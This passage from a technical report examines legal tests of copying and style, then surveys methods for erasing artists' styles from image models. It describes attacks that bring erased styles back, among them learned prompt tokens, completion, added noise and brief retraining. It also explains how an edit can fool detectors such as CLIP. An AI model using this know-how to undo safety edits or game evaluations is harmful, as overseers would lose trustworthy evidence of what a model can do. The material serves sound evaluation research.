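In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the January ruling, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. Such rehearings are uncommon, with only 15 in 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*. At the argument on 29 September, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to abolish the intrinsic test, as Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports. The Motion Picture Association had asked them to keep it, arguing in its brief, *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), that the test has worked for decades and that courts and litigants know it well. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. Until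 it does, the two-part test remains the law because it rests on older cases.

*Major Change in Copyright Law?*, from Law, disrupted, describes an alternative in which a judge would first decide which elements of a work are protected by copyright. The jury would then decide only whether the defendant had copied those elements.

The case is discouraging evidence about how well the intrinsic test detects copying. Von Drachenberg had traced the photograph and admitted at trial that features such as the finger pose and the lighting were very similar, but the jurors still answered no. She had also added movement to the hair and left out the black background and part of a wrist. A juror who compares overall feel can give such changes a lot of weight, so a tester who gave a panel the same instruction could easily record a false pass. Photographing the artist's canvases and showing them on the same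 screen as the model's pictures would at least remove the difference in medium.

### Recognisable elements in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite view of overall impressions on 4 December 2025, when it ruled in two joined cases, usually called *Mio/konektra*, about a table and a shelving system. Their makers had accused rivals of selling furniture that looked much the same. To find infringement, a court must establish that the rival product recognisably reproduces creative elements of the original. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) summarises the ruling and notes that the same overall visual impression is irrelevant.

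Creative elements are those that reflect the author's free choices and personality. The thickness of a shelf's tubes, for instance, doesn't count as creative if load limits dictate it. Copying even a relatively minor part of a work can infringe if that part is the author's own intellectual creation.

This rule would probably have favoured Sedlik if applied to the tattoo. He arranged the fingers and chose the lighting, and both choices are easy to recognise on the friend's arm.

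The ruling does not say who has to do the recognising. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art?* criticises the court for taking the idea from a case about sound recordings without explaining whose perception counts. The choice of observer could decide cases, because when expert and general readers compared literary imitations, the experts saw a consistent difference that the general readers missed.

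A test built on the EU rule would be good at finding borrowed pieces but much less useful for finding a style that runs through a whole body of work. It might miss a new landscape that gives exactly the impression of a painter's work but reproduces no identifiable element of any one painting. Yet a picture in a completely different style could infringe because it contains one distinctive figure from her best-known canvas.

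### Whether copyright protects style

In 2022 someone fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the model. Its images had different compositions from hers but plainly the same look. This is usually considered legal, because copyright protects the expression of ideas, not ideas themselves, and a style is an idea.

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues in *Elements of Style* (2024) that the claim that copyright does not protect style is wrong, or at best a tautology. "Style" can mean a genre, such as anime, which nobody can own. It can also mean the combined effect of many expressive choices by one artist. Copyright can protect an original combination of elements even if it protects none of them individually, so some of what people call style is protected expression. Sobel is describing the law as courts apply it, and says he is not arguing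 for stronger copyright.

His leading example is a 1987 case about Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of a self-absorbed Manhattanite's view, with the rest of the world shrunk to a strip beyond the Hudson. A film company used a similar drawing on a poster. The judge ruled for Steinberg and stressed the "striking stylistic relationship", citing the lettering, the sparse detail in the distance and the treatment of the horizon. But the poster also shared the cover's vantage point and much of its subject. The case shows that stylistic details can count when a court compares two particular pictures, but not that Steinberg could have stopped someone from drawing a kitchen in the same whimsical style.

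A claim to the style of a whole career is also hard to win because courts normally compare the disputed work with one earlier work at a time. In 2016 a New York court dismissed a claim by the painter Maya Hayuk, who said a Starbucks campaign had taken the overall feel of several of her paintings. The judge required her to show substantial similarity to a particular painting.

Sobel doubts that this rule is as firm as it looks. No federal appeals court has endorsed it for artistic style in a precedential opinion, and courts are flexible about what counts as one work. The Second Circuit, for example, added up what a trivia book had taken from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld*.

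Sobel illustrates the point with an imaginary artist who has painted 500 portraits and sold each one separately. A user asks an image generator for a portrait in her style, and the result isn't substantially similar to any one of the 500, so it doesn't infringe. But if she had also published all 500 in a book and the user had asked for page 501, then according to Sobel, a jury could find the same picture substantially similar to the book.

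The example depends on a picture resembling a collection without closely resembling any one work in it. This is possible in principle, and attribution methods rely on something like it when they compare a picture with the average of an artist's works. A court might not accept the book as one work for this purpose, but Sobel thinks it probably would, given that the artist published and sold it as one. If he is right, the scope of protection for her style depends partly on how she published her paintings, which has nothing to do with whether a model can imitate them.

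Abolishing the intrinsic test might make styles harder to protect, even though it would help plaintiffs such as Sedlik. Sobel observes that dissecting a style tends to reduce it to unprotectable techniques. A judge who considered Van Gogh's thick paint, short strokes and strong yellows separately could rule each one unprotectable. The style could be protected only if the judge also treated their combination as an element.

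### AI disputes over a "look"

Developers have a practical reason to call a resemblance stylistic, because doing so may help them defend a lawsuit. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability AI and others in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures that it says were in Stable Diffusion's training data. Stability AI asked the court in October to dismiss the case. According to the summary in PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), one of its arguments is that EVOX wants to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

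White backgrounds are a convention of product photography, so a court might well filter them out. But two appeal judges treated lighting and camera angle as part of Sedlik's protected expression. Whether a look counts as protected expression depends on the degree and combination of such choices, and no published rule sets the threshold.

Stability AI also argues that users, not the company, generate the pictures. That could determine who is liable, but it has no bearing on whether the model can produce the look.

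*Andersen v. Stability AI*, which Sarah Andersen and other artists filed in January 2023, could produce a more direct ruling. On Sobel's reading, part of their case concerns the overall style of their bodies of work. The defendants have replied that copyright doesn't protect artistic styles. The judge has moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to a schedule published early in 2026 by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI lawsuits. At that hearing he can decide issues that need no trial. He may resolve the case without ruling on style, for example by deciding whether training on the pictures was fair use.

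More such cases are coming. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month.

### Personas and the right of publicity

For personas, the law depends on whether the persona belongs to a fictional character, a real person or nobody.

Courts are more willing to look across several works when the dispute concerns a character. In 1995 a California court found that a Honda commercial infringed the copyright in James Bond. Its hero wore a tuxedo, stayed calm under pressure and had a dry wit, traits that the judge drew from the Bond films as a group. Sobel finds the conclusion unconvincing, but the Ninth Circuit approved the general approach in a 2015 case about the Batmobile. To qualify for protection, a character must

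1. have physical as well as conceptual qualities,
2. be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and
3. be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

A character's appearance may change from one work to the next so long as its identifying traits persist. Of the tests in this area, this one is closest to what a tester needs for a persona. A tester could list the traits that recur across a character's appearances, discard those common to its type, such as the suave spy, and check whether an edited chatbot still combines the rest. A purely textual character might fail the first condition in court, but a tester can ignore that condition. The method is of little use for a flattering persona, because that is a stock type.

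Real people can rely on the right of publicity, which in many US states lets a person control commercial uses of their identity. The best-known case about imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1988. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture. The court still held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product can violate her rights under California law.

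Jurors in such a case mainly decide whether listeners take the voice for Midler's, and they don't have to compare two works or filter out common elements. Raters in a removal test should answer a similar question. The other legal conditions, such as the singer's fame and the commercial use of the imitation, don't suit a removal test. A model that perfectly imitates an obscure singer, or imitates Midler for a user's private amusement, has still kept the voice.

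Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for digital imitations. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, restricts unauthorised digital replicas of dead performers in films and recordings. It covers computer-generated versions of a voice or likeness that are both highly realistic and readily identifiable, so a crude imitation that everybody recognises could fall outside it. *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 27* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that an AI committee in Australia recommended likeness rights in November 2026.

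These rules mostly concern how a person looks and sounds. A chatbot that writes exactly like a living columnist uses neither her face nor her spoken voice, so the rules probably would not cover it. The *Andersen* plaintiffs tried to extend the idea to pictures by alleging in their first complaint that Stability AI had also violated California's right of publicity.

### How well the legal tests fit a removal claim

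Suppose a developer says that a model has lost an illustrator's style, and a lawyer compares four of its pictures with her works.

| Picture from the edited model | Probable view of a US court | Does it show her style? |
|---|---|---|
| A close copy of her best-known picture | Substantially similar | Yes |
| A harbour she never drew, in her manner | Not substantially similar | Yes |
| Her best-known composition, redrawn as a plain photograph | Possibly substantially similar | No |
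| A harbour in no particular manner | Not substantially similar | No |

The two kinds of test give conflicting results on both the harbour in her style and the redrawn composition. The harbour is the more common problem, because a user who asks for a style usually wants a new subject. A model could keep producing such pictures and pass the legal test every time. The redrawn composition could come from an edit that weakened the link between her name and her brushwork but left a memorised picture in the weights. Such a model would no longer produce her style, but it could still expose its developer to a lawsuit.

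A finding of no liability is also weak evidence that two works are dissimilar. The jury in the tattoo case cleared four posts that contained the photograph itself. A plaintiff also has to show that the defendant's work came from hers, so a court could excuse a close resemblance that arose independently. A comparison with a model never trained on the plaintiff's work would show how often such resemblances arise.

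Courts also judge outputs that already exist, but a removal claim covers whatever the model might produce next. Applying the legal test more widely would be laborious because it compares works in pairs. Checking 1,000 outputs against an artist's 500 paintings would take 500,000 comparisons, and a jury needs hours or days for one. A developer could automate the comparisons, but substantial similarity has no accepted formal definition that a program could use.

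The filtering step is the most useful part to borrow. Before anyone scores an edited model's pictures, the tester can list the features the artist shares with her genre and exclude them as evidence of her style. For a children's book illustrator, these might include soft outlines, pastel colours and animals in clothes. The tester should still count combinations that only she uses, even if each feature in them is common. The tester only has to find out whether the model can still produce such a combination, not whether she owns it, as a court would.

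## Tests that try to bring the style back

Benchmarks, panels and juries mostly assess a model's output when someone asks for a style in an ordinary way. An *elicitation test* is a search for conditions under which the style returns. Most published elicitation tests are for image models, and they fall into four classes.

| Test | What the tester does | Access needed | Removal claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
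| Input search | Adjusts the prompt, or the numbers that encode it, until the style appears | Usually the weights | Any-input |
| Visual context | Supplies part of a picture and lets the model finish it | A way to feed in pictures, finished or unfinished | Any-input, if the context doesn't supply the style |
| Altered generation | Adds noise or steers the picture while it forms | Control of the generation process | No-trace |
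| Brief retraining | Trains the model a little more, often on examples of the style | The weights | Relearning |

Who could repeat a test depends on the access it needs. Customers of a hosted service can write prompts and perhaps upload pictures, so a test that needs the model's weights shows little about what they could do. Anyone who downloads a model can run all four tests.

A test that brings the style back gives much stronger evidence than one that fails to. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which a method called EraseAnything had removed Van Gogh. With ordinary prompts, a classifier still placed him among its top three artists for 12% of pictures. Three published prompt-search methods changed this to 4%, 8% and 36%, and brief retraining raised it to 76%. The first search alone would have made the erasure look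 more complete than ordinary prompts did.

### Redirection and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an edit could stop a model from producing a concept. It could redirect the model, so that the name no longer leads to the concept, or it could destroy the ability to produce it. Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. For a picture x,

probability of x given the name ∝ (probability of x) × (probability of the name given x)

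Redirection lowers the last factor. Without a prompt, the model is as likely as before to produce pictures in Van Gogh's manner, but it no longer connects them with his name. Destruction lowers the probability of such pictures. Either change can bring the left-hand side close to zero, and a test that uses only the name measures only that side, so it can't show which change occurred.

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to remove each of ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE recalculates the cross-attention weights so that the concept's name maps to something else. RECE repeats a similar edit on encodings that still produce the concept. ESD-x is like ESD-u but trains only the cross-attention layers. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at generating the target. The task-vector method trains a copy to generate more of the target, then shifts the original weights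 in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that restore the concept and trains the model against them.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, and the last column shows how often it recognised concepts that should have survived. For the learned word, the researchers used 100 pictures of the target to adjust the numbers encoding a made-up word until prompts containing it produced similar pictures. For completion, the original model ran the first ten of fifty steps and the edited model finished the picture. For added noise, they injected noise at every step, made 24 versions of each picture and kept the one with the highest CLIP score.

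| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
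| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts, but their results differ by up to seventy percentage points when the prompt includes the learned word. Lu and colleagues conclude that most current methods redirect the model, and that gradient ascent comes closest to destroying its knowledge of the target concept.

No single test would have been enough. A search for adversarial prompts recovered RECE's targets only 7.2% of the time, but the learned word recovered them 58.2% of the time, so a developer who ran only the first test could have called RECE robust. STEREO resisted both searches but still produced its targets in 21.2% of the completions.

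Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generated in place of the target as the edit grew stronger. A model that has lost a concept but still responds to its name should converge on a related concept, whereas a redirected model could generate anything. Models edited with gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on a consistent substitute, while the two ESD versions produced more varied images. The researchers acknowledge that redirection can also produce a consistent substitute, so this is only supporting evidence.

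### The results for styles

The percentages in that table don't cover styles. According to the appendix, Lu and colleagues left the artists out of the classification results and judged them by CLIP score. The average CLIP scores include the artists, but only as three of the thirteen concepts, and the paper doesn't report separate figures for them.

The evidence about styles consists of example pictures. After UCE removed Van Gogh's style, the style returned when the original model carried out only five of the fifty steps. The task-vector model had resisted the learned word, but it filled a hole in *The Starry Night* with a recognisable continuation. These examples show that a removed style can return, but not how often. Failure rates for objects may be a poor guide to the rate for styles, because a style can come back faintly.

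### When the test supplies the style

Several of these tests give the model a good deal of help, so a style that returns may not have come from the model.

The numbers behind the learned word may carry some of the style themselves, since people normally use this technique to teach a model something new from a few pictures. They can't be carrying all of it, at least for objects, because the same procedure recovered 71.2% of UCE's targets but only 0.6% after gradient ascent. The result therefore depends heavily on what the edit left behind. General damage doesn't explain the gap, because the gradient-ascent model still produced unrelated concepts about half the time.

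A completion test gives the edited model a picture whose first ten generation steps are already done and asks it to finish it. Those early steps largely settle the layout and colours, so an unfinished Van Gogh may already contain his palette and the sweep of his sky. The edited model could then appear to have kept the style when it was merely continuing what it was given. If a model that never learned Van Gogh finished the same pictures, its results would show how much of the style comes from the first ten steps.

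In the inpainting test, the model filled a hole covering only about a fifth of the picture. The classifier was applied to the whole picture and recognised the target between 62% and 69% of the time for every method, compared with 78% for the original model. Much of that recognition must come from the visible four-fifths. CLIP scores for the filled region alone are more useful, and they were lowest for STEREO.

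Some tests start from a finished work. A tester can run the generation process backwards from a genuine picture to find noise that leads back to it, then give that noise to the edited model. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that learned encodings or noise recovered in this way could bring erased concepts back over 90% of the time, even with an empty prompt, if the tester had access to the weights. With the recovered noise, a high rate may mostly show that the model can reconstruct a picture it was given. A tester could check this by repeating the test with a painter the model never learned. If that painter's works return just as often, the test can't show whether the style was erased.

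In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from such noise and adjust it until the edited model's predictions resemble the original model's. Their attack, IVO, therefore uses both a picture of the target and a model that can still produce it. They warn that a high success rate can come from fooling the detector, so they also require the picture to match the prompt. They check this with CLIP, whose scores also rise when the subject matches.

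The final version of the study by Lu and colleagues adds a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the target in unfinished pictures, steers each step of generation towards it. The classifier adds its own information about the concept.

Added noise is the cleanest of these tests because it contains no information about the target. But choosing the best of 24 pictures favours the target, and would raise the scores somewhat even if the noise did nothing. With UCE, a common generation procedure that adds moderate noise already produced the target 16.9% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the stronger noise. A removal claim that holds under one generation setting may therefore fail under another that ordinary users choose for unrelated reasons.

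### A model that had never seen a painting

Retraining a model on an artist's works teaches it the style, so its success is weak evidence of what it knew beforehand. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) showed that a model needs little prior knowledge of art to learn a style this way. They trained an image model from scratch on about nine million photographs, after filtering out pictures whose captions or contents suggested art. In a sample of 10,000 of the remaining pictures, they found no paintings, although about 0.7% contained other art, such as sculptures. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from captioned images, with one trained only on text.

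They then trained a small set of added weights for this model on between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. The adapted model produced new scenes in each artist's style. Its average CSD similarity to the artists' paintings was 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artists' names. Raters preferred its style 76.2% of the time. When the researchers adapted Stable Diffusion with the same technique and used both models to restyle existing pictures, raters judged the results about equally good.

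A tester who looked only at the final pictures therefore could not have told which model had already been trained on millions of artworks. If Van Gogh's style returns after an edited model trains on twenty of his paintings, a model with no earlier exposure to him might have learned the style from the same training.

The speed of relearning is more informative. Suppose the edited model needs 40 training steps to reach a given similarity to Van Gogh's style, and a comparable model that never saw his work needs 200. The edited model needed 80% fewer steps, which suggests that it kept something useful. If both need 200 steps, the retraining gives no evidence that a trace remains.

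The comparison model should be trained on other painters but not the target. A model trained only on photographs also has to learn what paint looks like, so almost any edited model might learn Van Gogh faster, even if it kept nothing specific to him. Instead of training a comparison model, a tester can use less compute by retraining the edited model on several painters who were absent from its original data and checking whether it learns Van Gogh faster than it learns them. Some styles are easier to learn than others, so the tester would need painters whose styles are about as hard to learn as Van Gogh's.

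Visual context may distinguish the models better than retraining does. Ren and colleagues also tried transferring a style during generation, with no training on the artist. This scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. Borrowing a style this way evidently requires some knowledge of art, though not necessarily of the particular artist.

A model can't learn a style from unrelated pictures, so retraining on them mostly avoids the risk of teaching it the style again. Li and colleagues cite a study in which an erased concept returned after this kind of training. This is much stronger evidence that the weights had kept the concept than a return after training on the concept itself.

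### Relearning results

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried two ways of retraining models that had been edited with UCE and ESD. One was DreamBooth, which teaches a model to associate a rare word with a few reference pictures. The other reversed the ESD edit by training the model towards the concept instead of away from it. Erased concepts often returned in convincing detail after little training, and Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits had only suppressed them. They also call it a paradox that tools for personalising a model can restore whatever erasure removed. But those tools can also teach a model unfamiliar subjects, so the DreamBooth result alone doesn't show that the concept was dormant.

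Tae and colleagues report figures specifically for styles. They used the unedited model to generate pictures in the target style and trained the edited model to match the unedited model's predictions, without any new artworks or photographs. This took about two and a half minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five on FLUX. The table shows how often the classifier ranked the artist in its top three, using 50 prompts per artist.

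| Model and erasure method | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after | Picasso, before | Picasso, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, ESD | 4% | 36% | 6% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion, EraseAnything | 12% | 76% | 16% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion, ConceptPrune | 12% | 34% | 26% | 76% |
| FLUX, ESD | 0% | 12% | 12% | 44% |
| FLUX, EraseAnything | 2% | 36% | 12% | 90% |
| FLUX, ConceptPrune | 14% | 18% | 10% | 86% |

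Picasso's style returned more strongly than Van Gogh's in every row, so results for one artist don't reliably predict results for another, even with the same method and model. The low rates for Van Gogh on FLUX might mean that the edits resist retraining, or that FLUX responded weakly to his name before the edit, as it often does with artists' names. The comparison starts from the edited models, so it can't separate these explanations. With 50 prompts, a change of four percentage points is only two pictures.

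These results show that the edits are easy to undo. They are much weaker evidence that the edited weights retained the styles, because the unedited model was the teacher throughout. The method also poses a limited practical threat, since anyone who has the unedited model can use it directly. If a developer releases only the edited model, outsiders would have a reason to undo the edits, but they couldn't use this method without the unedited model.

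Ordinary retraining can bring back an erased object sooner than an erased style. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, after an ESD-u edit, golf balls returned with only 50 training images, while Van Gogh's style took longer. The paper's explanation is that a style depends on many parts of the network at once, so retraining has to restore more of them. This fits the earlier finding that erased styles are spread over many layers, but one style and one object aren't enough to establish a general rule.

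After an ESD-x edit, Van Gogh's style didn't return. The paper's explanation is that standard retraining mostly changes the layers that ESD-u edits and leaves alone the cross-attention layers that ESD-x edits. If so, ESD-x passed because the retraining didn't change the weights it had edited. ESD-x did badly when Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that could bring back what had been erased, so its success here shouldn't count as evidence that the ability is gone.

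Deleting weights doesn't always remove a style for good either. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) restored the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo and Dalí after ConceptPrune had removed the weights most involved in producing them. The evidence is example pictures and a rise in CLIP similarity.

### Robustness and side effects

In Lu and colleagues' results, the methods that best resisted the learned word also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. UCE preserved 75.0% of unrelated concepts but resisted the word least, while gradient ascent preserved 52.2% and resisted it almost completely. In the example pictures for Van Gogh, gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with churches and with Picasso's style.

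*TEA* explains that the two aims conflict because a strong edit tends to affect unrelated prompts, while an edit that strictly protects those prompts leaves gaps for a searcher to find. The problem should be worse for styles than for objects, since painters have so much in common. Mild edits have side effects too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested six methods, including UCE and ESD, with more than 20,000 pictures per model, and all six affected neighbouring concepts.

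Some newer methods reportedly resist recovery better while also preserving more of the other concepts. Pham and colleagues achieved this with several existing methods by training on the target's name in many different contexts instead of on the name alone. However, their recovery attacks targeted nudity and copyrighted characters, so the results may not extend to styles.

*TEA* changes only the text encoder, and trains it until a second network can't tell encoded prompts for the target from encoded neutral prompts. Its designers prove that

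target rate ≤ neutral rate + g

where the rates are how often each kind of prompt produces the target, and g is the largest difference between how often any classifier in a suitably broad family flags the two kinds. If no classifier can separate the encoded prompts, the image generator can't respond to them differently. *TEA* reports the best resistance to prompt attacks among the methods it compares on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the lowest attack success on version 3.5. But the bound concerns averages over two sets of prompts, so it doesn't cover every possible input. The image generator is also exactly as it was before, and would paint Van Gogh again if someone reconnected the original encoder. *TEA* is a good candidate for a hosted service and no support at all for a no-trace claim.

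CeFlune, a method introduced by Li and colleagues, edits the generator itself. It compares the activity of each part of the network with and without the target's name in the prompt, then retrains the parts whose activity differs. The five attacks they tested, including IVO, had a lower average success rate against CeFlune than against any other method they compared. All five attacks search for inputs without changing the weights, so this result supports the any-input claim more than the relearning claim.

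In the retraining tests on Van Gogh and golf balls, Receler was the strongest existing method. It inserts small modules after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts. In the benchmark by Moon and colleagues, however, Receler seriously impaired the model's ability to generate closely related concepts.

The best choice of method therefore depends on the claim. CeFlune and *TEA* have the best recent results against input searches. Receler has the best against ordinary retraining, but it badly damages neighbouring styles. Gradient ascent resisted the widest range of tests, but those results are for objects rather than styles, and it damaged almost everything else. No published method has kept a painter's style from returning under all four classes of test while leaving the styles of similar painters intact.

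## How a model can pass without losing the style

Developers who erase a style often measure progress with the same score they later use as evidence of success. Optimizing hard for a score tends to make it a worse measure of what it was supposed to track, which economists call Goodhart's law. An honest developer who tries twenty versions of an edit and keeps the one with the lowest CLIP score is still selecting partly for pictures in which CLIP fails to detect the style.

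### Training against the detector

An edit can lower a picture's CLIP score by removing the style, or by changing the picture in ways that make CLIP miss the style. Training against the score rewards both equally, and CLIP often misses the style anyway. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP matched a picture better with "with Van Gogh style" or "without Van Gogh style". CLIP chose the right phrase for only 60.1% of his works in a set of real art, and for 78.8% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from prompts that named the style, though some of those may not have shown it. For parachutes, it was right at least 99% of the time. About a fifth of the unedited model's Van Gogh-style pictures would therefore already pass.

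George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, train an edit directly against CLIP. They average a picture's similarity to phrases such as "Van Gogh style" to get a score s. The penalty is zero if s is at or below a cutoff τ. Above it, the penalty is

λ[exp(α(s − τ)) − 1]

where α and λ set its steepness and strength. The cutoff protects unrelated pictures, but it also means that training gains nothing directly from changing a picture that scores below τ, even if a viewer would still recognise the style.

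George and colleagues therefore used a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the judge. It detected no sign of the target in 97% of pictures for objects and 99% for characters, but only 88% for styles. They don't report how many of the remaining 12% CLIP would have detected. In a test on the cartoon character Pikachu, they tried simply maximising the reward for a low CLIP score. The judge still scored removal at 98%, but the model's accuracy on unrelated prompts was 33%, compared with 88% for their own method.

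Researchers have known about CLIP's weaknesses for some time. *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts* (2024) used CLIP to judge styles because no existing detector could judge them accurately. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) argued against using CLIP scores to compare erasure methods. Among several methods that had removed the Eiffel Tower, the score favoured the one whose picture had least to do with the prompt. Yet *Concept Acupuncturist* (October 2026) still uses CLIP for one of its two main checks of removal.

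Better detectors can also become training targets. Lokesh and colleagues suggest using StyleJudge as a reward for training models that restyle pictures. If a developer used it to train an erasure edit, a tester would need a different detector. Developers should disclose every score they used to train the model or choose between versions, and testers should rely on detectors that the developer used for neither purpose.

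### When a second detector reverses the ranking

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares ten methods for removing Kelly McKernan's style. The table shows six of them, including the paper's own method, NLCE. A higher LPIPS distance is supposed to mean better removal.

| Method | LPIPS distance | Share in which GPT-5 saw McKernan's style |
|---|---|---|
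| Before erasure | – | 80% |
| NLCE | 0.43 | 55% |
| GLoCE | 0.41 | 97% |
| MACE | 0.39 | 74% |
| ESD-u | 0.30 | 100% |
| RECE | 0.29 | 55% |
| SLD | 0.22 | 50% |

SLD, which steers each generation away from the style, ranked worst of the ten methods by LPIPS but best by GPT-5. GLoCE ranked second best by LPIPS, but GPT-5 detected the style more often after the edit than before. The two rankings are almost unrelated (a rank correlation of about −0.2).

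GPT-5 may be wrong. It would be odd for erasure to make a style more common, and GPT-5 may have named McKernan whenever it was unsure. But the judge that George and colleagues used also found that ESD-u had removed styles in only 55% of pictures, while the trained classifiers in other benchmarks rated ESD among the most thorough methods. The artists and prompts differed, so this only hints that such classifiers miss styles that multimodal models detect.

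Pham and colleagues found an even sharper reversal when they tested methods on the actor Henry Cavill's face. Of seven existing methods, AGE had the best CLIP result but the worst rating from a multimodal judge. ACE had the worst CLIP result, but its pictures were rated by the judge as having almost no likeness to him. When detectors disagree this much, the tester should have people check the disputed pictures before reporting either result.

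### Shifting a few measured features

Detectors can also fail because they rely on features that viewers hardly notice. Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Glaze, a tool Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes barely perceptible changes to artists' pictures so that a model trained on them learns a different style from the one people see.

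Neither study involved erasure, but an edit trained against a classifier could exploit the same weakness. A tester can check for this by slightly blurring or resizing the pictures and running the detector again. A visible style should survive this, so if many pictures that passed now fail, the original result is suspect. Changes carefully made to fool a detector can survive resizing too, so people should also look at a random sample of the pictures that passed.

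Writers can defeat stylometry in prose without special training. For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked people to hide their own writing style, and then to imitate another author. The disguise reduced the accuracy of attribution methods to the level of random guessing. The imitations succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the attribution method. Language models can now do the rewriting. In *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), Alperin and colleagues used them to attack an authorship verification model, with success rates of up to 92% for disguise and 78% for impersonation.

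These results show that an author's measured habits can change quickly, but not whether readers would still recognise the author. An edited model that scores far from Jane Austen on Burrows's Delta could therefore have lost her voice, or only her usual rate of "and" and "but". Readers who know her novels can help distinguish the two. The tester can also keep part of the word list secret. If the imitations have moved away from Austen only on the words the developer knew about, the edit probably targeted the test.

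### Choosing favourable conditions

A developer can get a good result from a reliable detector by choosing an easy test. The most common easy test is a prompt that contains little besides the target's name. Pham and colleagues tested edited models on prompts like those used to train the edits, then on prompts that added context. After ESD had removed five objects, the target was missing from a classifier's top five guesses for 93.4% of pictures from the simple prompts, but for only 64.4% when the prompt also described a setting.

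The gap was wider for Mario, the video game character. A judge rated the likeness in UCE's pictures at 9.6 out of 100 when the prompt was little more than his name, and at 77.3 when the prompt described a stocky Italian plumber with a red hat and thick moustache but didn't name him. ACE's pictures scored 0 and 1.4. Pham and colleagues give no such breakdown for styles.

Some methods depend on the name by design. When NLCE removes several concepts, it first matches words and their encodings to find which of the concepts appear in the prompt, then activates only the edits for those. If it didn't recognise a description of a concept, the edit for that concept would stay off. Test prompts should therefore include names, names in longer scenes, and descriptions without names, in proportions fixed beforehand.

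The choice of artists also affects the result. *ActErase* (2026) tests Van Gogh, Leonardo and Picasso with fifty prompts per artist from an earlier paper. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) uses fifty artists whose styles Stable Diffusion reproduces faithfully. Neither covers artists whom the model imitates only moderately well. A fairer test would list every artist whom the original model can imitate to some minimum standard and draw from that list at random, with a fixed share from the less famous.

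A loose definition of success can make almost any edit look effective. *Forget-It-All* (2026) generates one picture with the original model and one with the edited model, using the same random seed, and counts a success whenever the edited model's picture has a lower CLIP score. A fall from 30.0 to 29.9 counts as much as a fall to 15. An edit that changed pictures at random, with scores as likely to rise as to fall, would be counted as a success about half the time.

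*Concept Acupuncturist* uses CLIP to test whether each picture is more similar to a description of the target than to an unrelated phrase. If it isn't, the picture counts as clean. The result depends on which unrelated phrase is used. An orchard in Van Gogh's style might match "an orchard" better than "Van Gogh style" and pass, but it would probably fail if the alternative were "a parachute".

A developer can also choose the metric after seeing the results. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced a method called AGE and compared it with another method, AP, at removing artists' styles. AP did better by CLIP score (21.57 against 22.44, where lower is better), while AGE did better by LPIPS (0.80 against 0.78, where higher is better). The paper reports both scores, but a less open developer could have published only the LPIPS score.

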